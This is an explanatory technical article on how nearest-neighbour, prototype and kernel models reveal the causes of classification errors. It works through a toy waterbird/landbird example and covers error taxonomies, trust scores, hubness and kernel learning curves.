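# What prototype, nearest-neighbour and kernel models reveal about generalization failures

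## How example-based models make a prediction, and what it means for one to fail

Machine-learning models that sort inputs into classes learn from training data, which consists of examples already labelled with the right class. Many of these models, including neural networks, end up as a long list of numbers in which no single example is visible. Example-based models instead compute each prediction from the similarities between the new input and particular examples, which are either stored unchanged or condensed into a few typical cases. When a prediction is wrong, a person can therefore list the examples behind it. The main kinds of example-based model are k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), prototype models and kernel models. All of them are old, and simple enough to work through with pencil and paper.

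### Three rules for predicting from examples

k-NN has no training phase to speak of. It stores the training data, finds the k examples closest to the new input, and returns the label that most of them carry (or their average, where the thing to predict is a number).

A nearest-prototype rule first condenses the training data into prototypes, which are points or image patches that each represent a class or part of one. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, the average of its training examples, and the rule returns the class whose average is closest to the input.

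Kernel models use every training example at once, with weights:

f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i)

Here x is the new input and the x_i are the training examples. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are and corresponds to an inner product of their features (multiply the two lists of features entry by entry, then add up the results). With two classes coded as +1 and −1, the sign of f gives the class. Training chooses the coefficients a_i jointly to make f close to the known labels, so each coefficient depends on all the labels, not only the label of its own example. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) gives a slightly more general form, with an added constant and an optional nonlinearity. When the kernel falls off with distance, the examples closest to the input tend to dominate the sum, which *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022)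 identifies as the source of the method's interpretability.

### Seven birds

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds using two numbers for each photograph, one for how webbed the feet look and one for how much water is in the background. The invented training data contain three landbirds, L1 to L3, and three waterbirds, W1 to W3. The test bird is a waterbird standing on land, with webbing 2 and water 1.

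| Bird | Webbing, water | Squared distance to test bird | K | a | a × K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.83 | −0.21 |
| L2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.83 | −0.21 |
| L3 | 0, 1 | 4 | 0.06 | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| W1 | 3, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +1.05 | +0.53 |
| W2 | 3, 5 | 17 | 0.00 | +0.67 | 0.00 |
| W3 | 3, 6 | 26 | 0.00 | +0.67 | 0.00 |

The closest training bird is W1, so k-NN with k = 1 correctly returns "waterbird". With k = 3, the neighbours are W1, L1 and L2. L1 and L2 are both landbirds and outvote W1, so the prediction is wrongly "landbird".

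For the prototype rule, the landbirds average (0.67, 1) and the waterbirds average (3, 4). The test bird is 1.33 from the landbird centre and 3.16 from the waterbird centre, so this rule also returns "landbird". Webbing contributes 1 to the squared distance of 10 from the waterbird centre, and water contributes the other 9. On webbing alone, the test bird would be closer to the waterbird centre (1 against 1.33). The error comes from W2 and W3, two correctly labelled waterbirds photographed over open water, which move the waterbird centre away from the test bird.

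The kernel model takes a little more work. Let K = 2^(−d²), where d is the distance between two birds; this is a Gaussian kernel, scaled to keep the numbers easy. Identical birds score 1, birds one unit apart score 1/2, and birds two units apart score 1/16. Now require f to equal +1 on each training waterbird and −1 on each training landbird. W2 and W3 are so far from the other four birds that they practically drop out of the others' equations, and L1 and L2 sit symmetrically, so they share a coefficient p. Writing q for the coefficient of L3 and r for that of W1 leaves three equations:

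(17/16)p + (1/4)q + (1/32)r = −1

(1/2)p + q + (1/512)r = −1

(1/16)p + (1/512)q + r = 1

The solution is p ≈ −0.83, q ≈ −0.58 and r ≈ 1.05, so the last column of the table adds up to about +0.07. The kernel model barely gets the bird right, and only because of one training example, W1. Refitting the model without W1 lowers f to −0.44.

Refitting without W1 gives −0.44, while striking W1's term out of the original sum gives −0.45, because refitting also shifts the coefficients of the remaining birds. The difference is tiny here but can be larger. If the data had held W1 twice, the standard solution would have split the coefficient between the two copies, and removing one copy and refitting would have changed nothing. The terms of the sum therefore show exactly how the model reached its output, but they are only a rough guide to what would happen without a given example.

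### Where the rules came from

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed nearest-neighbour classification in 1952, according to Wilson (1972). In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved its best-known result, that with unlimited training data the rule with k = 1 errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. The proof assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Psychologists were meanwhile studying how people categorise things. Posner and Keele (1968) taught people to classify distorted versions of a pattern without showing them the original. According to the abstract, as reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, people then classified the original more easily than other new patterns from the same category, as one would expect if they had formed a prototype. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that stored examples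 could account for such results without a prototype, and across four experiments their theory fitted people's judgements better than its rivals did. Their model divides the summed similarity to a category's stored examples by the summed similarity to all stored examples. For the test bird, the similarities in the table add up to 0.56 for landbird and 0.50 for waterbird, so the model has a 53% chance of wrongly answering landbird. The kernel model uses the same similarities but answers waterbird, because fitting reduces the weights of the three landbirds, which resemble one another, while W1 has no close neighbours and keeps its full weight.

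### Naming what went wrong

The pair of numbers for each bird is its representation, the list of numbers by which a model describes an input. In a neural network, a hidden layer can provide the representation. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, describes this formally as a set of features that maps each object to a point. All three rules use only those points, so two birds with the same numbers must get the same prediction, even if they differ in other ways. The choice of units also matters. Dividing the water values by 5 makes the prototype rule get the test bird right, but k-NN with k = 3 still gets it wrong.

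A generalization failure is a wrong prediction on an input that was not in the training data. Meek separates such failures from errors on the training data, and the example contains both. k-NN with k = 3 labels W1 a landbird, even though it has stored W1 with the correct label, because the three nearest stored points are W1 itself and the landbirds L1 and L2. The prototype rule makes the same mistake. k-NN with k = 1 cannot mislabel a training point unless two identical points have different labels. The kernel model above cannot either, because its coefficients reproduce every training label.

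The water in the background is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that the link between them holds in the training data but not in general. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) also illustrates this with birds and backgrounds. The training waterbirds average 4 for water and the landbirds 1, but water does not make a bird a waterbird. Webbing separates the six training birds perfectly, and *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this kind of feature a core feature. W1 goes against the spurious pattern, but a model with few such examples has little to correct it. If W2 and W3 had also been photographed on land, both would be at (3, 1), and both k-NN with k = 3 and the prototype rule would classify the test bird correctly.

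This also shows a weakness in diagnosing errors from a list of neighbours. For k = 3, the list includes L1 and L2 but not W2 and W3, although their distance from the test bird also contributes to the error. The list shows which examples were close, but someone still has to work out which ones should have been.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it is used on. One training waterbird in three stands on land. If most waterbirds stand on land where the model is used, it will repeat its mistake often. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In subpopulation shift, the spurious feature divides the data into groups, some of which are rare in training. For example, CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, contains very few blond men, so models that learn to recognize blond hair typically learn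 to use gender as well. In domain shift, the data come from a new source. The Camelyon17 benchmark, for example, uses tissue images from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing, and differences in how the hospitals stain their slides can mislead a model. A single wrong prediction does not prove either kind of shift, since a model can also fail on an unusual input from a familiar source.

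### Faithful and post-hoc explanations

The explanation "L1 and L2 were among the three nearest, and both are landbirds" is faithful to the k = 3 error because it describes what the model's computation used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone such as a judge relies on it.

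A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure computes after training, and it may or may not be faithful to the model. For example, the rule "landbird if water is below 3" is not faithful to k-NN with k = 3, even though the two agree on all seven training and test birds. The rule ignores webbing, which k-NN uses in every distance it computes. For a bird with webbing 5 and water 2, the three nearest neighbours are W1, W2 and L2, so k-NN predicts "waterbird" while the rule predicts "landbird".

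Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, and that any other explanation is wrong somewhere, though the user may not know where. A second model can also copy the original's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin recommends building models that supply their own explanations.

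Jacovi and Goldberg are less sure about that remedy and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, which many language models use to weight the words of their input. Researchers took attention weights to be built-in explanations until tests cast doubt on that reading. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes the same complaint about inherently interpretable designs more broadly. The claim is easy to check for the seven birds, since anyone can redo the sums. It is harder to check when a deep network supplies the representation, because then only the final comparison can be inspected directly.

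In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish faithfulness from reliability, which is the match between a model's predictions and the world. They argue that even perfect scores on both would not show that the model works the way the world does. For example, the account of the k = 3 error is entirely faithful, but we learn nothing about waterbirds from it.

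### Why a network's weights do not display the sum

Training examples also shape a neural network, but nobody can read them off its weights. Standard training, gradient descent, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the total error. That error is a sum over examples, so each adjustment is also a sum of small contributions, one per example. The network keeps only the running total of these contributions. The same can happen in a kernel model. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) gives two ways to write such a model, f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) and f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features and w is a single list of weights. Both forms give identical predictions. With the two bird features as φ, w would be two numbers, and no one could recover six coefficients from them.

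Domingos nevertheless proved that, in the limit of very small training steps, a network's output equals the untrained network's output plus a sum of the form Σ a_i K(x, x_i). The kernel here compares how the network's outputs for the two inputs respond to small changes in the weights, accumulated over all of training. Domingos describes the weights as a "superposition" of the training examples and concludes that this greatly improves the interpretability of deep networks. That conclusion seems too generous, because listing the terms requires the network's gradients for every example at every stage of training, and the finished weights don't contain them. As Domingos notes, the coefficients also change with the input, whereas in an ordinary kernel model they stay fixed.

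Rudin therefore classes deep networks as black boxes, too complicated for anyone to follow. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, similarly argue that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so explanations computed afterwards may succeed but are not guaranteed to. For language models, researchers can test the faithfulness of explanations only through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

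There is reason to hope that the simple models can still help. Lippl and Stachenfeld derived failure modes from kernel theory and then found the predicted behaviour in several kinds of deep network. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that can retrieve the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to that of its output, though they stress that similarity does not imply causation.

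Together, these arguments amount to the claim that example-based models show why a prediction failed, that deep networks do not, and that the diagnosis from the small models also applies to the large ones.

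## Sorting a single error by its cause with nearest neighbours

A wrong prediction can come from a fault in a label, the features, the learning algorithm or the choice of training examples, and each fault needs a different repair. Meek divides prediction errors into four types that roughly match these faults and proves that every error involves at least one of these types. Nearest-neighbour methods make some of the types easy to tell apart, but they almost completely hide one common fault.

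### Four types of error

Meek assumes that every object has one correct label. A mislabelling error is a training example whose recorded label is wrong. A representation error occurs when no classifier that the algorithm can produce gets all the training examples right. This happens either because the features leave out something that matters or because the algorithm can only draw certain kinds of boundary between the classes.

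A learner error occurs when the algorithm could have produced a classifier that fits the training examples but produced a different one. Sometimes the search failed to find the best classifier. In other cases the search worked, but a classifier with a few training mistakes scored better under the algorithm's scoring rule, as can happen when the rule also penalizes large weights.

Finally, a boundary error is a wrong prediction on a new input that can be fixed by adding that input to the training data with its correct label and retraining.

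The proof is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gets a training example wrong. If any training label is wrong, there is a mislabelling error. If all the labels are right, there is a learner error if the algorithm could have fitted them and a representation error if it could not. Now suppose the labels are right and the model fits them all, but it gets a new input wrong. We then add that input with its correct label and retrain. If the new model fits the whole enlarged training set, the failure was a boundary error. If it doesn't, there is a learner or representation error, because all the labels are correct.

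The theorem shows that at least one of the four faults is present, but not that the fault caused the particular error. A single wrong label anywhere in the training data is enough to satisfy the theorem, even if that label had no effect on the prediction.

### What 1-NN rules out

Meek calls a learning algorithm consistent if it reproduces all the training labels whenever it can produce a classifier that does so. (Statisticians use the word for methods whose error approaches the lowest achievable level as the data grow.) 1-NN, which is k-NN with k = 1, is consistent in Meek's sense. It contradicts a training label only when two examples have identical features but different labels, in which case no 1-NN classifier could fit both. A consistent algorithm makes no learner errors, so any error 1-NN makes on its training data must come from a wrong label or from the representation.

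With k above 1, other examples can outvote a training point's own label. This happened to W1, the training waterbird on land, at k = 3. It is a learner error, because 3-NN could have classified all six training birds correctly if it had stored a few more birds like W1. Meek does not insist on consistent algorithms, because an inconsistent one may do better on new inputs. For inconsistent algorithms, Meek suggests retraining with different settings to see whether the error goes away. For k-NN this means changing k, and the error on W1 goes away at k = 1.

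Once learner errors have been dealt with, a person has to look at the data, and Meek tries to limit how much they must check. An invalidation set is the smallest training set that still contains an error. For 1-NN, it has at most two examples, a pair with the same features and different labels. For a consistent linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, the maximum is the number of features plus two.

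The linear result follows from a theorem that Paul Kirchberger published in 1903. If no straight boundary separates two finite groups of points described by d features, then some d + 2 of the points cannot be separated either. With two features, webbing and water, that means four birds. If two landbirds are at opposite corners of a square and two waterbirds are at the other corners, a straight line can separate any three of them by class, but not all four. With 1,000 features the limit rises to 1,002 examples, which is too many to check comfortably by hand, while for 1-NN it stays at two.

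### Two birds with the same numbers

Suppose two training photographs both have webbing 2 and water 1, but the first is labelled "waterbird" and the second "landbird". 1-NN must give both the same answer, so it contradicts one of the labels. These two photographs are the invalidation set.

Perhaps both images show waterbirds and someone mislabelled the second, in which case correcting the label removes the conflict. Or perhaps both labels are right and the birds differ in something the features leave out, such as bill shape. If bill shape were a third feature, with value 5 for one bird and 7 for the other, 1-NN could store both without conflict.

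The recorded data are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the cases. Someone who knows about birds has to look at the photographs. Meek therefore proposes a procedure in which the computer finds the conflicting examples and a person checks their labels. The person corrects any wrong label, or adds a feature if the labels are right. Meek calls the procedure idealized, and notes that people may fail to correct a label because they make mistakes or because the definition of the class is unclear.

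The procedure also depends on a visible conflict between labels. If a mislabelled bird has features that no other training bird shares, 1-NN repeats the wrong label, and no other label contradicts it.

### The fault that retraining hides

A simple program can test for a boundary error by adding the input with its correct label, retraining the model, and checking whether the prediction is now right. For 1-NN it almost always is, because the input becomes its own nearest neighbour. The prediction can only still be wrong if an existing example has exactly the same features and a different label. The test therefore counts nearly every generalization failure of 1-NN as a boundary error, whatever caused it.

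A landbird photographed over open water has webbing 1 and water 5. Its nearest training bird is W2, at a squared distance of 4, while the nearest landbird, L2, is at 9, so 1-NN wrongly classifies it as a waterbird. The bird has the same webbing as L1 and L2, so the error occurs because the distance measure gives too much weight to water. Adding the bird to the training data corrects this one prediction, so it counts as a boundary error under the test. But the distance measure has not changed, and 1-NN also misclassifies another landbird with webbing 1 and water 9, which is at a squared distance of 16 from the newly added bird and 13 from W3.

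The same thing happens if the nearest neighbour has a wrong label. Adding the input fixes its own prediction, but the wrong label remains and can still cause errors on nearby inputs.

### Three checks on the neighbours

Looking at the neighbours before retraining recovers some of what the boundary test misses. Three measurements are useful, and all of them are cheap.

The first thing to check is the distance from the input to its nearest training example. If it is unusually large compared with the distances between training examples and their own nearest neighbours, this suggests that the training data contain nothing like the input, and that more examples of its kind would help.

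If the distance is ordinary, the next check is whether the neighbours' labels agree. A mixed neighbourhood means the input lies where the classes meet or overlap. If the nearest example has a different label from the examples around it, its own label may be wrong. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a reliability score for labels. For each training example, the method looks for the smallest number of neighbours, from 11 to 51, whose majority vote matches the recorded label. The score is 1 divided by that number, so a label that matches the majority only when many neighbours are counted gets a low score. Researchers also use neighbour agreement in a network's hidden layers to find mislabelled examples.

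Agreement among neighbours can mislead, though, when a correct example is rare. The three training birds closest to W1 are all landbirds, so W1 looks mislabelled. But its label is correct, and it is the only training bird that goes against the spurious link between water and waterbirds, so deleting it during data cleaning would make the model worse.

The last measurement is whether the neighbours change under a second distance measure, such as one with rescaled features or a different representation. If they do, and the new neighbours have the correct label, the original measure is a likely cause of the error. Di Salvo and colleagues ran the same neighbour-based rule on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using representations from eight pretrained networks. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 92%. Only the representation changed, so it accounts for the difference. Yet the boundary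 test would have attributed almost all of the errors to missing examples.

Here are the checks for the original test bird, which k-NN with k = 3 gets wrong, and for the landbird over water:

| | Waterbird on land (2, 1) | Landbird over water (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training bird | 1 | 2 |
| Labels of the three nearest | water, land, land | water, water, land |
| The three nearest after dividing water by 5 | the same three birds | three landbirds |
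| Likely cause | mixed neighbourhood, too few waterbirds on land | too much weight on water |

Neither distance is unusual, since the training birds are between 1 and 2.2 from their own nearest neighbours. The boundary test is a good guide for the waterbird on land, since adding that bird to the training data corrects both its own prediction and the one for W1. Only the second distance measure reveals the problem with the landbird over water, which combines familiar features in a new way. Such combinations can also cause errors in kernel models.

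The checks are rules of thumb. Choosing the second measure takes some idea of what might be wrong with the first. For example, dividing water by 5 is obvious only to someone who already suspects that water is misleading.

### Noise and missing data

The distance and agreement checks roughly correspond to two sources of error that Cover and Hart's theorem separates. One is missing data, and the other is noise, meaning that inputs with the same features can have different labels.

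With unlimited training data, the nearest neighbour of an input is practically identical to it. Suppose 90% of the birds with a certain pair of numbers are waterbirds. The best possible classifier always answers "waterbird" there and is wrong 10% of the time. 1-NN copies the label of one bird from the same mixture, so it is wrong whenever that bird and the new one differ. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound for two classes:

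R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

R is the error rate of 1-NN with unlimited data, and R* is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve using the same features. Gneiting (2012) sums up the result in *On the Cover-Hart Inequality* as meaning that a sample of one contains half the information of an infinite sample.

If there is no noise, R* and R are both zero, so every error that 1-NN makes would eventually disappear with more data. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) shows that the best error bounds in this case come at k = 1, though any finite sample still leaves some error. With noisy labels, a larger k can average out some of the noise, so k = 1 makes errors easiest to diagnose but isn't always the most accurate choice.

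*Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier*, by Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh, gives an example with two overlapping bell-shaped classes. The lowest achievable error is 15.9%, but 1-NN has an error of 22.5% even with unlimited data. The extra 6.6 percentage points come from relying on a single noisy neighbour.

*Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) proves a bound on the expected error of 1-NN trained on a finite sample, assuming that the probability of each class changes by at most L per unit of distance. The error is at most a noise term, which does not depend on the sample, plus L times the expected distance to the nearest training example. Only the second term shrinks as the data grow, which is the reason to check the distance first.

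Cover and Hart's inequality can also be used in reverse, to get a lower bound on the achievable error from the 1-NN error. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) does this to estimate how well any attacker could guess from encrypted traffic which website someone is visiting. For two classes, a 1-NN error of 18% gives a lowest achievable error of at least (1 − √(1 − 0.36))/2, or 10%. With finite data this is only an estimate, because part of the measured 18% may come from having too little data. It also describes the whole data set, so it can't be used to identify which errors are due to noise.

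Noise here includes both random labelling mistakes and uncertainty from missing features. R* is the lowest error achievable with the given features, so if bill shape would determine a bird's class but nobody recorded it, the resulting uncertainty counts as noise. Like Meek's two-example case, the theorem therefore does not distinguish bad labels from missing features.

A bad distance measure, however, counts as missing data, because it only does harm while the data are limited. *Bayes, not Naïve* notes that the guarantee does not depend on which distance measure is used. With enough birds, the nearest neighbour would have nearly the same webbing and the same water, even under a measure that overweights water. The boundary test therefore cannot distinguish a bad measure from a shortage of examples.

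### The trust score

The checks so far are for people to carry out one error at a time. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, combine distance and label agreement in a single number that can be computed for any classifier, before anyone knows the correct answer. Within each class, they first discard a fraction of the training examples that lie in the sparsest regions and may be outliers. The trust score is then

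trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest remaining example. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one.

Without the discarding step, the k-NN prediction with k = 3 for the waterbird on land scores 1/1.41 = 0.71, which is a correct warning. For the landbird over water, the wrong answer "waterbird" scores 3/2 = 1.5, which is falsely reassuring. Dividing the water value by 5 lowers this score to 0.3, so the score's reliability depends on the distance measure. The score is also a poor check on 1-NN. Because 1-NN always predicts the closest class, the score can never fall below 1 without the discarding step.

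Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and reasonably well-separated classes, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. They note that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since even the best possible classifier makes errors where the labels are noisy.

In their tests on five small data sets, the trust score separated right from wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. This held for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, though the advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image sets the score helped little or not at all, and the authors call their result on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result".

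Later tests on images mostly agree with that. The usual baseline is softmax confidence, the highest class probability that a network outputs. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine ways of scoring confidence on six sets of medical images, and none consistently beat softmax confidence. The trust score did well on some sets but clearly worse on kidney-cell images and chest X-rays, where the network's representation separated the classes less well.

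*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested five image networks on 77 shifted versions of the ImageNet photographs, for a total of 385 comparisons. One of its measures was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On one widely used network, the trust score had an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.854 for softmax confidence. Across all 385 comparisons, the trust score matched or beat softmax confidence in only 17 by AUROC, and in 130 by the paper's preferred measure, which is based on the error rate among the predictions a system accepts.

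Their explanation is that the network's last layer already uses the directions that separate the classes, so distances between classes add little information to its confidence. Something similar may explain why distance did worse than confidence in *ShiftGuard* (2026), which scored predictions by their distance from the centre of the predicted class. Wrong predictions were farther from the centre on average, but distance had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Adding distance to a combined score made that score worse.

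Neighbours can still add information that the confidence lacks. Shin and Kim removed the directions in which the training data vary most, then measured an input's distance to examples of the predicted class in the remaining directions. Combining this distance with softmax confidence gave an AUROC at least as high as confidence alone in 379 of the 385 comparisons. The gains were small. Of the three networks they report in detail, the one that gained most went from 0.832 to 0.841. The method cannot catch an input that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

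*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports a bigger gain from checking the answers of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, against image prototypes. Across ten data sets with finely divided categories, the best version raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87. This is likely because CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text, so comparing it with other images adds new evidence.

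Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, use the trust score and the classifier's confidence to adjust sets of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Standard methods achieve this on average, but their sets leave out the right label too often when the classifier is confident and wrong. The adjustment made how often the sets contained the right label more even across groups of images. On ImageNet, with images grouped by confidence and by how highly the classifier ranked the true label, the average deviation from 90% fell from 33 to 24 percentage points. The sets also grew from 4 labels to 22 on average, though they shrank on one of the other data sets.

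### Many features, few useful neighbours

Jiang and colleagues found that representations with many features were harder for the trust score. The same problem affects all three checks.

Part of it is simply the amount of data needed. Snapp and colleagues show that, for smooth distributions, the error of 1-NN with M training examples and n features is approximately

R + a / M^(2/n)

where R is again the error with unlimited data and a depends on the problem. The second term is the part due to missing data. Halving it takes 2^(n/2) times as many examples: twice as many with 2 features, about 1,000 times as many with 20, and about 10^15 times as many with 100. "Collect more examples" is good advice for the seven birds but can be useless for a representation with hundreds of features.

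Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows, because the gap between the nearest and the farthest point can shrink until all points are almost equally far away. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with random points in 300 dimensions, where most distances are around 25 and none is below 20. A little noise is then likely to change which point is nearest, and an ordinary distance to the nearest neighbour no longer shows that the training data contain a close match. Checking the neighbours with a second distance measure becomes unreliable too, because almost any change will reshuffle them, whether or not the original measure was at fault.

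Real data are often less extreme than random points. Photographs of birds may have thousands of pixels, but they differ in far fewer ways. Jiang and colleagues prove that when data lie on or near a surface with few dimensions, the accuracy of their method's density estimates depends on the dimension of that surface rather than the number of features. Still, *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) reports that distance concentration affects a wide range of real and synthetic data sets, with some exceptions.

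Another difficulty is that some training examples become neighbours of almost everything. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest neighbors in high-dimensional data*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. As the number of dimensions grows, a few points, called hubs, appear in a great many neighbour lists, while many points appear in few or none. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) reports the same effect with the Gaussian kernel, the type used for the seven birds.

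*GICDM* (2026) explains why this happens with bell-shaped data. In high dimensions, two random points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to nearly every other point. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs instead.

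A hub is weak evidence about the cause of an error, since it may be on the list of neighbours only because it is central and may have little in common with the input. A mislabelled hub can also cause errors on many inputs, while correct examples that never appear as neighbours have no influence. The software package *scikit-hubness* (2019) measures hubness and adjusts distances to reduce it. A simpler precaution is to count how many other inputs have the same example among their nearest neighbours before attributing an error to it.

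## Kernel regression: predicting errors from the similarity function and the data

Nearest-neighbour checks start from an error that has already happened, whereas kernel regression also lets us predict errors in advance. A formula takes the kernel, the distribution of inputs and the target (the function that gives the right answers), then predicts the average error for any number of training examples and shows which parts of the target cause it.

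### Two ways to divide up a prediction

Kernel ridge regression, a standard way to fit a kernel model, chooses the function f that minimizes

Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²

The first part is the squared error on the training labels y_i. The second is a penalty on complicated functions. The kernel determines what counts as complicated, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best function always has the form f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i). For such functions ‖f‖² equals aᵀKa, where K now stands for the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

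a = (K + λI)⁻¹ y

where I is the identity matrix. The kernel model for the seven birds is the case λ = 0, in which f fits every training label exactly. When λ is above 0, rearranging the solution gives a_i = (y_i − f(x_i))/λ, so the examples that the model fits worst have the largest coefficients.

Each a_i depends on all the labels, but a second way of writing the same prediction separates them:

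f(x) = Σ s_i(x) y_i, with s(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training examples. The weights s_i do not depend on any label, so s_i y_i is the exact contribution of label i to the prediction.

For the waterbird on land, the weights are 0.23 for each of L1 and L2, −0.06 for L3, 0.49 for W1 and almost zero for W2 and W3. L3 is a landbird, yet its label slightly raises the waterbird score because L3 resembles L1 and L2 and helps fit their labels, which makes their coefficients smaller. The weights can also be used to calculate the effect of a labelling mistake without retraining. If someone had mislabelled L1 as a waterbird, the score would have been 0.07 + 2 × 0.23, or about 0.54.

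The penalty can itself cause an error. As λ grows, the coefficients approach y_i/λ, so for large λ the model predicts the class with the larger summed similarity to the test bird, as in Medin and Schaffer's model. Here that class is "landbird". The model already misclassifies the test bird at λ = 3.

### Patterns that a kernel learns early and late

An eigenfunction of a kernel K is a function φ for which averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives ηφ(x), a constant multiple of φ(x). The constant η is the eigenvalue, and it is large when inputs that are similar under K also tend to have similar values of φ. Any target that the kernel can express is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients c_1, c_2 and so on, and the square of each coefficient measures how much that eigenfunction contributes to the target.

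In a simpler bird problem, u is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, v is +1 for webbed feet and −1 for unwebbed ones, and all four combinations are equally common. The kernel K = uu′ + 0.01vv′ gives background 100 times as much weight as webbing. Its eigenfunctions are u, with eigenvalue 1, and v, with eigenvalue 0.01.

The penalty explains why v takes longer to learn. A component of size c adds λc²/η to the quantity that the model minimizes, so including v costs 100 times as much as including u. Each training example adds a little to the benefit of including it. After P examples, the average fitted function contains this fraction of each component of the target:

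Pη / (Pη + κ)

The number κ solves κ = λ + Σ κη/(κ + Pη), where the sum is a correction for components that the model has not yet learned. The model has half learned a component when P = κ/η, which takes roughly 100 times as many examples for webbing as for water.

Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan turned this account into a formula for the error, first in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020). The version by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, also covers noisy labels. Without noise, the expected squared error is

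E = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ c² (κ / (κ + Pη))², with γ = Σ Pη² / (κ + Pη)²

The sum adds up what is still missing from each component, and the factor in front accounts for the luck of the draw in choosing training examples. With λ = 1, the formula gives these errors as a share of the target's total size:

| Training examples | Target: water background (u) | Target: webbed feet (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 92% |
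| 100 | 0.01% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.8% |

Both targets are equally simple to describe and the data contain both features, so the difference comes entirely from the kernel. If water and webbing had equal weight, the error for webbing after 10 examples would be 1.4%. Unlike the boundary test for 1-NN, the eigenvalue lets us calculate how many extra examples a bad similarity measure requires.

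Canatar and colleagues use the term "task-model alignment" for how well a kernel matches a target. They measure it with C(k), the share of the target that lies in the k eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. In the example, C(1) is 1 for the water target and 0 for the webbing target. A target that is 80% water and 20% webbing has C(1) = 0.8 and an error of 19% after 10 examples, nearly all of it from webbing. If two targets are defined on the same inputs and one has a higher C(k) for every k, that target has a lower relative error at every number of examples.

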